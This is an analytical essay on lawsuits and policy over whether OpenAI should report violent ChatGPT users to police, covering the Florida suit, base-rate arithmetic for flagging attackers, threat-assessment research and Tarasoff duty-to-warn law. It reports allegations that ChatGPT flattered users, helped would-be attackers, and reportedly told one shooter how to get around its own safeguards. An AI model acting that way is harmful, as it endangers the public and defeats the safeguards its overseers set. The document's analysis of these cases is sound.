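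On 28 September Uthmeier asked for an injunction. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports his argument that OpenAI cannot properly regulate its own technology. The request is narrower than that headline implies, since it would stop OpenAI only from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (Rohrer, 2026) explains that the request is part of the June suit. No ruling on it was publicly known in early December.

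### What the 42 attorneys general asked for

A letter from December 2025 and an investigation that became public six months later are separate events. People sometimes confuse the two when they describe OpenAI as being under investigation by 42 attorneys general.

Attorneys general from 42 jurisdictions, including Florida, sent the letter to 13 companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Gizmodo's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Others Receive Warning Letter from Dozens of State Attorneys General* dates it 9 December 2025. MediaPost's *AGs To Big Tech* counts the signatories as 41 states and the District of Columbia, but the list in *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, has 38 states, the District and three territories.

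The signatories objected to what they called "sycophantic and delusional outputs". The law firm Fox Rothschild (2025) explains that sycophantic outputs are aimed single-mindedly at winning the user's approval. An example would be a chatbot agreeing with a paranoid man that his family is plotting against him. The firm says the letter reminded companies of state laws that require them to warn users of risks and forbid them to market defective products. Inside Investigator, a Connecticut news outlet, read the letter as a threat of civil and even criminal prosecution.

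The Pennsylvania office says that the signatories asked for safety testing, recall procedures and clear consumer warnings, with commitments by 16 January 2026. *Attorney General Tong Joins Bipartisan Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025), from the Connecticut Attorney General's Office, gives the same list. Neither office mentions reports to the police or the FSU shooting. Of the five tragedies they name, only a murder-suicide in Connecticut involved an attack on somebody else. The letter supports Uthmeier's complaint about the chatbot's answers, but it is poor evidence that 42 attorneys general want to make companies report users to the police.

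The investigation became public in June 2026, when Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reported that a coalition of states had requested information "on a wide range of topics". AP's *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* says several states issued a subpoena about users' safety. AP asked a dozen attorneys general for details and got no reply. Neither outlet gives the number of states or says whether they are the states that signed the letter. OpenAI said it would respond constructively.

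### How often chatbots help would-be attackers

Researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested ten chatbots by posing as 13-year-old boys planning shootings, bombings and assassinations. Malwarebytes, a security company that summarised the results in April 2026, reports that eight of the ten helped more than half the time. ChatGPT helped in 61% of cases, Perplexity in 97% and Meta AI in 100%. Only Anthropic's Claude and Snapchat's My AI discouraged violence.

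The most useful finding is that some companies' chatbots resisted requests that others answered almost every time, so refusing was technically possible. The percentages are harder to interpret because they depend on what the researchers counted as assistance. Companies also change their chatbots often, so results from early 2026 may not describe the ones in use by December. The summary gives no results for harmless users asking about similar subjects, so a chatbot could get a perfect score by refusing every question about violence, including a historian's.

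The test also differs from the FSU case because the researchers posed as boys planning attacks, while each of Ikner's questions had an ordinary explanation. A chatbot trained to refuse the researchers could still have answered him.

Florida cites other evidence that ChatGPT is too agreeable. The Washington Post analysed 47,000 conversations and found that ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". That may reflect a habit of flattery, but most questions people ask a chatbot are harmless, and "yes" is often the right answer. The complaint also cites a May 2026 Mother Jones article whose reporter says ChatGPT gave him "chilling advice" while he pretended to plan a mass shooting.

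Everytown for Gun Safety, an American group that campaigns for stricter gun laws, made a stronger claim in a report that the press covered at the start of October. According to Newsradio WFLA Orlando's *AI Report* (2026), Everytown says that AI is making mass shootings worse, gives the FSU case as an example and calls on companies to improve their safeguards. Cases in which an attacker used a chatbot can't establish that AI makes shootings worse, because hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT, and some killers would have used it even if it made no difference to what they did. Researchers would need evidence that attackers with chatbots succeed more often, or kill more people, than similar attackers without them.

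### The reply that the answers were public information

OpenAI's spokesperson Drew Pusateri told NBC that ChatGPT had given Ikner factual answers he could have found across the internet, and that it "did not encourage or promote illegal or harmful activity". In June the company said its models had repeatedly encouraged the people in the cases behind Florida's suit to seek real-world support, AP reported. eWeek's *Florida Sues OpenAI Over Child Safety Concerns* reports that OpenAI says it trains its models to be safe and to decline to help in some dangerous conversations.

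Brown makes the same argument at greater length in *Reason*. She objects to the claim that ChatGPT "advised" Ikner, because describing which shootings attract attention is not the same as recommending one. She calls it "silly" to think he could not have carried out the attack without the chatbot, when a basic search would have given him the same information. She also notes that, according to the lawsuit by Chabba's widow, ChatGPT suggested he see a therapist and twice directed him to a suicide prevention hotline.

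Her point about searching is a strong reply to the claim that ChatGPT caused the deaths. It matters less to the criminal theory, because an accomplice is still liable even if the killer could have found help elsewhere. The lack of any evident intent protects OpenAI against that theory.

Unlike a basic search, a chatbot can also combine facts into an answer to the user's exact question, offer information the user did not request, and keep answering for as long as the user likes. Florida alleges that ChatGPT volunteered some details when Ikner asked about ammunition. How much such help adds is an empirical question, but it would probably matter most to someone who was confused, in a hurry or unable to judge what they found online. Because Ikner was still asking about his guns minutes before the attack, even a short delay might have mattered, though nobody can know whether a refusal would have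 stopped him.

### Would better refusals reduce the need for referrals?

A mistaken refusal annoys a novelist or a hunter, who can look elsewhere for the information, while a mistaken report to the police can send armed officers to their home. A company can therefore refuse on much weaker evidence than it would need to report someone. It can also refuse in seconds, whereas a report takes time to reach the police.

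Brown doubts that refusals would achieve much. She argues that they would make ChatGPT less useful to people with good reasons to ask about guns or past shootings, and that a motivated criminal would not give up. Her objection is fair against a ban on whole subjects, but weaker against limits on the most practical details, which few people asking out of general curiosity need. OpenAI's October 2026 changes, which reduce the detail ChatGPT gives about past attacks, are closer to such limits.

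Such limits would have stopped ChatGPT from answering many of Ikner's questions only if it had connected them. A question about when the student union is busy is dangerous only in light of the others, and it would be absurd for a chatbot to refuse to answer it for everyone. But if ChatGPT could have recognised the pattern in his messages, it could also have flagged his account for review, and an employee would then have had to decide whether to call the police. Refusals based on such patterns might therefore lead to more referrals, at least at first.

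They would also do nothing about people who don't need the chatbot's help, such as the woman in Bonita Springs who used Claude like a diary. Claude was one of only two chatbots that discouraged violence in the Center's test, yet its maker still found users it thought the police should know about. OpenAI banned Van Rootselaar's account, which goes further than refusing her an answer, but the ban did not prevent the attack.

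Refusals may make referrals more accurate. A curious user who gets no answer will often drop the subject. A user who keeps rephrasing the request, or pretends to be writing a novel after admitting to a real grievance, gives a reviewer better evidence than one who asks a single alarming question. Some persistent users will just be stubborn or testing the chatbot, so a refused request should not automatically lead to a police report.

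The threat of prosecution could lead companies to report more users or fewer. Brown expects that firms facing liability for murder would report anyone who asked about mental health, guns or historical violence. They might instead make their chatbots refuse more often, which is cheaper and doesn't expose users to the police. But the aiding theory depends on what a company knew, and if its reviewers read a dangerous conversation, prosecutors can later use that knowledge against it. The company therefore has reason to report the user promptly, but also to avoid reading the conversation in the first place.

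## Whether planned violence can be told from talk

Most of the dispute depends on how well a company can tell the few users who are planning an attack from the many who only write about violence. If companies can do this reliably, a reporting law would do little harm to privacy and might save lives; otherwise, it would mostly send police to people who meant no harm. Diab and other opponents of compelled reporting argue that attackers are too rare for even good software to pick out. The arithmetic supports this argument, but it doesn't show that the reports would be worthless.

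### A worked example

Nobody knows the base rate, which is the share of all users who are planning an attack, so the figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose a chatbot has one billion users, 100 of whom are planning an attack, and software flags 90% of the planners and, by mistake, 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 90 planners and about a million other people, so only about one in 11,000 flagged users would be planning an attack.

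Employees then review every flagged account. If they were as accurate as the software, they would recognise 90% of the planners and wrongly report 0.1% of the others. They would report 81 planners and about 1,000 other people, so 7.5% of the reports would be right. If the company told them to report on weaker evidence, they might catch 95% of the planners but wrongly report 1% of the others. They would then find four or five more planners and report about 9,000 more people who were not planning an attack.

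| Illustrative figures | Planners | Others | Planners as a share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 100 | 999,999,900 | 0.00001% |
| Flagged by software | 90 | about 1,000,000 | 0.009% |
| Reported after strict review | 81 | about 1,000 | 7.5% |
| Reported after looser review | about 86 | about 10,000 | 0.85% |

Before any screening, the odds that a given user is a planner are about one to ten million. The software flags planners 900 times as often as it flags other people (90% against 0.1%), so a flag multiplies the odds by 900. The strict review multiplies them by 900 again, raising them to about one to twelve. The looser review multiplies them by only 95 instead of 900.

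This multiplication works only if errors at the two stages are independent, so that reviewers clear harmless users the software flagged as easily as they would clear any other harmless user. That is unlikely, because reviewers read the same text that misled the software, such as a thriller draft that reads like a plan. If reviewers wrongly reported 5% of the harmless users the software flagged, instead of 0.1%, they would report about 50,000 of them along with the 81 planners, and fewer than one report in 600 would concern a real planner. If they repeated every mistake the software made, they would report all of the harmless users it flagged. A company can reduce these shared errors by giving reviewers information that the software did not use, such as the user's earlier conversations.

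The result also depends on the number of planners. If there were 1,000 planners instead of 100, about 45% of the reports after strict review would be right, and if there were ten, fewer than 1% would be.

Even 7.5% is not obviously bad. Police would presumably want to hear about someone with a one-in-thirteen chance of being about to attack a school, and some of the other people reported might be dangerous in another way, such as planning to kill a partner. But about twelve in every thirteen reports would concern someone who was not planning a school attack. Whether that is acceptable depends largely on what the police do to those people.

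For a long time, OpenAI made far fewer reports than in the example. The Wall Street Journal reported that the company typically referred 15 to 30 cases a year, according to Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*. If 100 users were planning violence, a company that made 30 reports a year would miss at least 70 of them, even if every report were correct.

### How often attackers reveal their plans

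The example assumes that software can catch 90% of planners. It can do so only if nearly all of them write something revealing, and research on past attackers suggests that many would not.

Threat assessment means judging whether someone may carry out a targeted attack by looking at what they do and say, not at a profile of their characteristics. Practitioners look for leakage, which means telling a third party about an intended attack. *Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings* (Peterson, Erickson and colleagues, 2021) covers 170 people who carried out mass public shootings in the United States between 1966 and 2019, each of which killed at least four people. Of these attackers, 79 (46.5%) had told somebody that they intended to do harm. Only 35 had threatened a shooting, while the other 44 had threatened violence more generally. About four in five of all the attackers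 gave no specific warning that the researchers could find.

Young attackers and those who targeted schools gave warnings much more often. Leakage occurred in 18 of the 21 cases in which the attacker was 20 or younger, and in 12 of the 13 attacks on schools below college level, but in only four of the nine attacks on colleges. Van Rootselaar, who was 18 and attacked a secondary school, was in both of the groups that gave more warnings. The FSU case is harder to place because Ikner was 20 but attacked a university. That attack also killed two people, too few to meet the researchers' definition.

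Earlier studies that Peterson and colleagues summarise found leakage rates between 58% and 87%. The highest figure comes from a study of the 15 deadliest shootings, which journalists and police investigate most thoroughly. Peterson and colleagues' own study used public records, so it may have missed warnings that never became public.

It is unclear how far these figures apply to chatbots. Of the 79 attackers who leaked, 52 did so in person and only ten online, usually to people such as partners and colleagues. Someone who boasts to a colleague may not tell ChatGPT the same thing, while someone with no friends might tell it much more.

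The systematic review *Leaking in Intimate Partner Homicide* distinguishes leakage from "leaking", a broader term that also covers fantasies, preparations and a preoccupation with earlier attacks. Ikner's questions about past shootings would count as leaking, but the messages made public contain no leakage because he announced no plan. The behaviour must also occur early enough for somebody to intervene. His questions on the morning of the shooting may have come too late, since they began less than three hours before it.

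Peterson and colleagues think threat assessors who concentrate on specific threats may miss chances to intervene, because so much leakage is vague. This supports OpenAI's decision to stop expecting a target, method and time. But because the study included only attackers, it can help estimate how many attackers a flag might catch, not the false-positive rate. For example, 40 of the 170 attackers had shown an interest in past mass violence, but many harmless people share that interest, including criminologists and true-crime podcast listeners.

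The study's main finding was that leakage was associated with earlier suicidal feelings and with counselling, but not clearly with a desire for fame. Peterson and colleagues interpret leakage as a cry for help. Companies may therefore find it hard to tell a future attacker's messages from those of a suicidal person, and OpenAI has said it does not refer suicidal users to the police.

### How well software recognises violent intent

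There is little research on detecting threats to life in text. *Large Language Models for Detection of Life-Threatening Texts* (2025) proposes classifiers built on open models such as Llama 2 and reports finding only a few earlier studies, some on Urdu. Most newer work concerns related tasks, and none of the studies below tested software on messages from people who later carried out attacks.

The closest test of this is *AICompanionBench* (2026), which measured how well 20 language models judge conversations with companion chatbots. Of the 465 conversations that the researchers had labelled safe, individual models marked between 3% and 90% as harmful. The models had particular trouble with implicit intent and with categories such as physical aggression.

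The lowest of these rates, 3%, is thirty times the 0.1% in the worked example and would produce 30 million mistaken flags among a billion users. That figure would exaggerate the problem, because companion chats contain much more emotional role play than homework requests do, and the models were looking for several kinds of harm besides violence. But the rate varies widely by model, from 3% to 90%, and companies don't say how theirs performs.

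*SITO* (2026) audited a commercial text-safety service on six categories of harm, which did not include planned attacks. The service wrongly flagged harmless messages in three categories, including bullying. If 1% of messages were harmful, only 18% to 36% of its flags in those three categories would be correct. Planners in the worked example are 100,000 times rarer than harmful messages would be at that 1% rate. The vendor publishes no false-positive figures for any of the six categories.

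High scores in other studies depend on the data used for testing. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) describes a small classifier trained on a language model's internal activity to detect harmful text. Its F1 score, which combines the share of harmful items it finds with the share of its flags that are correct, was 99% on one dataset but about 83% on two others. The share of correct flags falls as harmful items become rarer, so a company cannot assume that a score from a test set full of harmful examples would hold on a service where almost everyone is harmless.

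Harmless conversations that resemble dangerous ones make the problem worse. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) reports that a scam detector raised false alarms on 2.7% of ordinary conversations but 6.6% of innocent ones that resembled scams. The second figure is rough because it comes from only five errors in 76 conversations. Still, one would expect a higher rate for such conversations, and this is the reason to doubt that reviewers' mistakes would be independent of the software's.

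A system that examines messages one at a time may also miss a pattern. For *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026) worked with three mental health support workers to write scenarios about depression, psychosis and domestic abuse. Each contained five worrying details, which the researchers put either into one message or among everyday requests in a long chat. GPT-5.5 and three other models responded as the support workers wanted in 26% to 59% of chats when the details were in one message, but in only 3% to 6% when they were spread out. Two Claude models responded as wanted in 59% to 87% of chats with the details spread out.

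The study concerned distress, not violence, and it measured the chatbots' replies. A company might run separate software to detect what those replies miss. But some models did far better than others, which shows that the difficulty is not inherent in the task. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports progress on the same problem, with safe replies improving by 16% in long conversations involving harm to others. It gives neither the starting rate nor the number of harmless users whom the new system classifies as dangerous.

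The number of false flags also depends on whether a company screens single queries or whole accounts. ChatGPT handles more than 2.5 billion queries a day, according to Mother Jones (2026), an American magazine. If software checked every query separately and wrongly flagged 0.1% of them, it would produce 2.5 million false flags a day. Screening whole accounts would produce far fewer, but each would take longer to review. Spending five minutes on each of the million flagged accounts in the example would occupy more than forty people for a year, and an account like Ikner's, with 13,000 messages, would take much longer than five minutes to read. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of OpenAI reviewers who cannot keep up.

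### Fiction, jokes and unwanted thoughts

Much of the writing that resembles planning comes from people with no violent intention. *AICompanionBench* describes a user who wrote, during role play with a companion chatbot, that a man was dragging her away as her screams fell quiet. Some models classified this as physical aggression. Fiction can also be misclassified. *What Helps Language-Model Agents Review Violent Video?* (2026) first defined a threat broadly enough to include giving orders, and the software tagged 715 lines of speech, many of them ordinary commands in film dialogue. When the definition was limited to threats of violence, the number fell to 129.

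Dark humour and exaggeration are harder to exclude by definition. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) includes a rule for identifying users who intend to hurt others, which excludes fiction, games, role play and metaphor. Yet its example of a real threat is a single angry line saying that some "swine" will die, which a football fan might type after a bad refereeing decision. People often disagree about what counts as violent content, as *Uncovering Hidden Violent Tendencies in LLMs* (2025) points out, and language models are poor at interpreting circumstances outside the text. If human judges disagree about the right answer, a measured error rate depends partly on their opinions.

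Intrusive thoughts are unwanted images or urges, sometimes of hurting someone the person loves. They are a common symptom of obsessive-compulsive disorder, and people who have them are usually horrified and don't want to act on them. A new father might tell a chatbot that he keeps picturing himself stabbing his baby. Software or a hurried reviewer could mistake this for a specific threat against an identifiable victim. The signs that he is safe are his distress and his efforts to avoid the situation, and he may not mention either unless somebody asks.

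Researchers and journalists produce the most convincing imitations of someone planning violence because they are trying to. In a test for Mother Jones (2026), which Florida cites in its complaint, a reporter kept up the pretence for about 20 minutes and pressed on when the chatbot resisted. Judging by the chat alone, he would have looked more dangerous than Ikner did for most of the previous year. A reviewer could have cleared him only by looking beyond the chat to find out who he was.

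A company could avoid many of these mistakes by ignoring anything presented as fiction or as a hypothetical, but people planning real violence can present their questions the same way. According to The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’* (2026), Mother Jones has reported that Van Rootselaar, on her second account, got answers by calling a question hypothetical. The magazine did not disclose its sources. If the report is right, a company following this rule would have ignored her question.

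### What a careful reviewer could have inferred

In the weeks before the FSU shooting, a reviewer reading Ikner's account would have found repeated thoughts of suicide, anger about women, and an interest in McVeigh. He also asked what happened to school shooters in court, according to reporting by the Tallahassee station WCTV, cited by Mother Jones. These conversations would have justified concern, mainly for his own safety, but not telling the police that he was planning an attack.

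OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which is about 1.2 million people if ChatGPT has 800 million weekly users. Even if all 100 planners in the worked example were among them, only one in 12,000 of the group would be planning violence. Screening for Ikner's other preoccupations as well would narrow the group, perhaps a great deal, but nobody has published figures on how much.

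On the last morning, however, a reviewer who saw Ikner's questions about a shooting at FSU, the student union and his guns together should have called the police immediately. But a reviewer could have seen them together in time only if a system had connected the messages, possibly across separate sessions, and alerted someone within minutes.

The reviewers of Van Rootselaar's June 2025 messages had more evidence to consider. Over several days she described gun violence, and the families allege that OpenAI's system flagged her account for "gun violence activity and planning", according to Michigan Public (2026). "Planning" may only be part of the name of a category in the software. The Canadian Press, citing Mother Jones, says OpenAI closed the account because she had asked for advice about mass killings targeting a famous real shopping mall. If so, she had named a place, though not the one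 she attacked.

A careful reviewer could reasonably have concluded from this that she was preoccupied with killing people and that somebody should find out more about her. The reviewer could not have inferred that she would attack her school, or that she would do it in February. The reviewer also could not have known that she had allegedly simulated a mall shooting on Roblox, and even that would be as consistent with a violent fantasy as with a plan. Threat assessors would have asked her family, her school and the police about her before judging the danger. OpenAI's staff had only the chats, and their disagreement suggests that the chats were ambiguous to the people best placed to read them.

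People who know how events turned out tend to overestimate how predictable the outcome was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. This bias affects how people read the evidence in both cases. Reporters and lawyers searched Ikner's 13,000 messages knowing what to look for, and the few dozen they quote now seem to lead up to the attack. A reviewer in March 2025 would have seen the same messages among questions about haircuts and homework. When Van Rootselaar's logs become public, everyone who reads them will also already know what she did.

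Suicide prevention shows how misleading this can be. Peart and colleagues cite a study of 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services. At the last contact, staff had judged 88% of them to be at low or no immediate risk, though many had known risk factors. The study can't show whether the staff judged badly, as the 88% figure suggests, or whether nobody could have done better, because it included only people who died. It left out patients with the same risk factors who received the same assessment and survived.

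Hindsight can distort OpenAI's account as well. O'Leary said the company would now refer the June 2025 account, but by then the company knew about the shooting. The statement therefore doesn't show that reviewers using the new criteria would pick that account out from similar ones. The failure to report the user is clearer in hindsight, as Geist said, but at least some staff reportedly wanted to call the police before the shooting.

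The staff's warning would be stronger evidence if they rarely gave one. According to Inshorts' summary of the Journal's report, staff pressed for more referrals than the usual 15 to 30 a year, which suggests that they wanted to report other users too, though nobody outside the company knows how many.

### What companies would have to publish

AI companies disclose almost none of the data needed to judge whether planned violence can be told from talk. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) examined 27 public documents from six large American AI companies. None of the companies set out the specific facts that decide whether it refers a user to police. The paper also cites Christakis, who found that the companies' criteria, referral numbers and error rates remain largely undisclosed.

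Outsiders could replace most of the invented numbers in the worked example if companies published the number of users at each stage from screening to referral, with separate totals for threats against other people. Companies should also say which conversations they don't screen. Mother Jones reports that AI companies rarely look at chats on the plans they sell to businesses, which at OpenAI cover more than nine million users.

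To measure false positives, a company would need to test its software and its reviewers on fiction, role play, jokes, safety research and accounts of intrusive thoughts, and publish the results for each. It should give the same cases to several reviewers separately and report how often they disagree. It would also need to learn from the police what they found after a referral. A visit from an officer may stop an attack, so the fact that no attack happened would not prove that the report was mistaken.

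Missed attackers are harder to count. In the worked example, the software misses ten planners among nearly a billion unflagged users, so a company would have to check about 100 million accounts at random to find one. It would do better to start from known attacks and check whether each attacker had an account and, if so, at what stage the system missed them. Such cases are few, so several companies would probably have to pool them.

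A blind test could address hindsight bias. An independent researcher could mix the messages of known attackers, cut off at the date of the original review, with those of users who had raised similar flags and are not known to have hurt anyone. Trained reviewers who didn't know the outcomes would then rank the cases by how dangerous they seemed. The test would need strict confidentiality, and cases as famous as Tumbler Ridge would need heavy editing so that nobody recognised them. If reviewers ranked Van Rootselaar's June messages near the top, the families would have strong evidence that her account stood out, whereas a middle ranking would make it much harder to say that OpenAI should have known.

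## Whether courts will find a duty to warn

On 18 November 2026, OpenAI and Altman asked a federal judge in California to throw out all 41 lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, as McIntyre (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*. The plaintiffs argue that the company should have called the police about Van Rootselaar even though no statute required it to. A court can decide whether it should have without knowing how often reviewers misjudge users in general, because a negligence case concerns what one company knew about one user. But the plaintiffs must first show that OpenAI owed the victims a duty of care, because without that duty OpenAI wins even if it was careless.

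### Strangers, therapists and Tarasoff

In the United States and Canada, people ordinarily have no legal duty to protect a stranger from someone else. If a customer in a bar overhears two men planning a murder and tells no one, the victim's family cannot sue her. This rule covers only failures to act, so it would not protect her if she made the danger worse by lending the men her car.

Courts make an exception when the defendant has a special relationship with the dangerous person or with the victim. A prison has one with its prisoners, and a hotel has one with its guests. In these relationships, the defendant usually has some control over the dangerous person, or the victim depends on the defendant for safety.

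The California Supreme Court extended the exception to psychotherapists in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a psychologist at the university's hospital that he was going to kill a young woman when she came back from a summer in Brazil. He didn't name her, but the psychologist could easily have worked out that she was Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. Officers questioned him, decided he was rational, and let him go after he promised to stay away from her. The psychologist's superior then ordered staff to take no further steps to confine Poddar. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her that October.

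The court held that a therapist must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim once the therapist concludes, or by professional standards should conclude, that a patient is a serious danger to someone. Depending on the case, that could mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking other steps. The defendants objected that nobody can predict violence reliably and that patients would stop confiding in therapists. The majority answered that it required only ordinary professional skill, and that this psychologist had predicted correctly. On confidentiality it wrote, "The protective privilege ends where the public peril begins." Justice William Clark dissented, arguing that the duty would damage treatment and so lead to more violence.

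Tarasoff is less helpful to the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs than its reputation suggests. The psychologist had already called the police about Poddar, who still killed Tatiana Tarasoff. The court also rejected the claim that the campus police should have warned her. It found that they had no special relationship with her or with Poddar, even though they had detained and questioned him.

California later narrowed the duty. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the county had released a boy who said he would kill a young child in his neighbourhood but did not say which one. He killed a child within a day of his release. The state's Supreme Court held that the county had no duty to warn the local police or parents, because the boy had not threatened anyone in particular. Section 43.92 of the Civil Code, which the legislature added in 1985, makes therapists liable for failing to protect someone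 from a patient only if the patient has told them of a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. A therapist who makes reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and the police meets this duty.

### The suits before Judge Corley

The litigation began in April 2026 with seven suits by families and survivors, including the mother of a girl who died and a 12-year-old who survived being shot, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026). The thirty complaints of 2 September brought the total to 37, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. British Columbia and the local school district are also plaintiffs. Eby has blamed OpenAI for the September suits, saying the company walked away from mediation.

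The September complaints allege that OpenAI knew Van Rootselaar was planning the attack and made a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities. McIntyre describes a narrower claim, that two employees who reviewed the account believed she posed a credible threat of serious physical harm and recommended contacting Canadian authorities. If only two of about a dozen people believed this, it is harder to say that the company as a whole had concluded she was dangerous, but their recommendation may still be enough to show that the company had a warning it should have taken seriously.

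The province makes the same accusation about the rejected recommendation, as Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting* reports, but claims different losses. It says it has had to pay for a replacement school and mental health care, and it wants the court to order OpenAI to change how it handles conversations that could lead to violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). American courts often refuse to let governments recover the cost of public services from whoever made them necessary. British Columbia could therefore lose on grounds that would not affect the families' claims.

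Mark Stacey, whose wife was killed at the school, made the Tarasoff argument in a filing on 29 October, saying that OpenAI had a responsibility similar to a psychotherapist's because ChatGPT played a therapist-like role for some users, including Van Rootselaar. OpenAI and Altman replied in their November motion that the Tarasoff duty does not apply to them because neither they nor ChatGPT is a "licensed psychotherapist" under California law.

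### How far a chatbot company resembles a therapist

OpenAI's reply is true, but it doesn't settle the question, because section 43.92 limits the liability of psychotherapists without making them the only people who can owe a duty to warn. Tarasoff compared therapists with doctors who fail to warn a family about a contagious disease. If OpenAI is not a therapist, it also can't claim the statute's protection. The plaintiffs therefore need to show that OpenAI's relationship with Van Rootselaar had the features that mattered in Tarasoff, even without a therapist's licence.

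The plaintiffs have a fairly strong argument that users confide in ChatGPT. People tell it things they would tell few others, and Van Rootselaar described herself to it as a minor struggling with her mental health. In Tarasoff, however, confidentiality was a reason against the duty to warn, though the majority thought public safety outweighed it. Confidentiality helps the plaintiffs mainly by showing that the company received warnings nobody else could have heard. But a bartender may also hear such things, and no court treats a bartender as a therapist for that reason alone.

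Knowledge is harder to compare because OpenAI's was split between a program and its staff. Poddar's psychologist talked to him, formed a view and acted on it. Van Rootselaar talked to ChatGPT, and the employees who worried about her had never communicated with her, so they could not ask what she meant. If the relationship was with ChatGPT but the staff had the knowledge, a judge must decide whether to combine the two. One good reason to do so is that OpenAI built the program and employed the staff, and companies can seldom escape liability by dividing a job between departments. But the combination would still differ from therapy, because the people judging the danger had no contact with the user.

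OpenAI's reviewers also lacked a therapist's training, although the company says it trains them and gives them access to mental-health experts. That matters because the Tarasoff court measured the therapist's conduct against the standards of an established profession. Chatbot reviewers have no comparable standards, and companies disclose very little about the ones they use, so a jury would have little guidance in deciding what a reasonable reviewer would do. If the plaintiffs can prove that staff actually found the threat credible, they will have less need to show what the reviewers should have concluded.

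The analogy between OpenAI and a therapist is weakest on control. A therapist sees a patient regularly, can change the treatment and can start the process of having the patient confined. OpenAI could close Van Rootselaar's account, and did, but she opened another. Although it had complete control over what ChatGPT told her, it had almost none over what she did. In this respect its reviewers look more like the campus police in Tarasoff, who assessed Poddar once and let him go. Stacey could answer that the police had no continuing relationship with Poddar, whereas ChatGPT had talked to Van Rootselaar for days and would have continued.

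Even if Corley accepted the whole analogy, the plaintiffs might lose. A therapist in California is liable only when a patient threatens a reasonably identifiable victim. According to Mother Jones, Van Rootselaar asked about a famous shopping mall. Nobody has publicly shown that in June 2025 she named her school or any of the people she later killed. If she had said the same things to a licensed therapist in San Francisco, the therapist might not have been liable to the families. It would be odd for a court to borrow the therapist's duty and apply it more strictly to a software company. The plaintiffs could argue that *Thompson* is different because the court there was partly protecting public programmes for releasing young offenders, which have no parallel at OpenAI.

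Even if a court finds a special relationship, California judges can still limit or refuse a duty after weighing policy factors from a 1968 case, *Rowland v. Christian*. These include how foreseeable the harm was, how closely the defendant's conduct was connected with it, how blameworthy the conduct was, and what burden the duty would place on the defendant and the community. The court would consider much of the public dispute over needless reports and users' privacy at this stage.

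### Failing to act and making things worse

The plaintiffs have an argument that does not depend on a special relationship. The rule about strangers protects only people who fail to act, and the plaintiffs say that ChatGPT acted. "This is technology where the chatbot is helping plan murders," their lawyer Jay Edelson told reporters, according to Claims Journal.

Mother Jones, relying on unnamed sources, has reported conversations that would support him. In one, ChatGPT reportedly praised a gun accessory Van Rootselaar had made and later advised her on it, and in another it told her how to get around its own safeguards, according to The Canadian Press. When Corley ordered the release of the chat logs, she described ChatGPT's responses to Van Rootselaar as a central issue in the cases. She was describing the plaintiffs' allegations and did not find that the responses caused anything.

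California's Supreme Court has upheld a verdict against a company whose broadcasts led to a death. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a radio station offered prizes to the first listener to reach a disc jockey who was driving around Los Angeles. Two teenagers racing to find him forced another car off the road and killed its driver. The station was liable even though it had no special relationship with the teenagers, because its own broadcasts had created the risk. The comparison with ChatGPT is imperfect, since the station urged its listeners to hurry, while OpenAI didn't urge anyone to commit violence. Still, giving a user an answer that makes an attack easier is closer to the station's conduct than failing to warn police is.

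A manufacturer is responsible for injuries caused by a defect in its product even if it had no relationship with the injured person. California extended this protection to bystanders in 1969, in a case about a car with a faulty drive shaft, and Florida did the same in 1976. The victims of either shooting could therefore bring a defective-product claim over ChatGPT's design although they had never used it. They would have to show that ChatGPT is legally a product, that its design was defective, and that the defect led to the shooting, but not that OpenAI knew anything about the particular gunman.

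### The FSU suits

The people suing over the FSU shooting rely more on ChatGPT's answers, because nobody at OpenAI is known to have read Ikner's messages. Vandana Joshi filed the first widely reported federal suit on 10 May 2026. According to Martin, she claims OpenAI should have built guardrails that would alert someone that police might need to investigate "to prevent a specific plan for imminent harm to the public". In effect, she treats the failure to call the police as a design defect.

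*Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation* also names Ikner as a defendant. Two women sued separately, in *Mall v. OpenAI Foundation* and *Askins v. OpenAI Foundation*, and named Altman instead of Ikner. Another survivor, Reese Gourley, sued in August (Cross, 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*).

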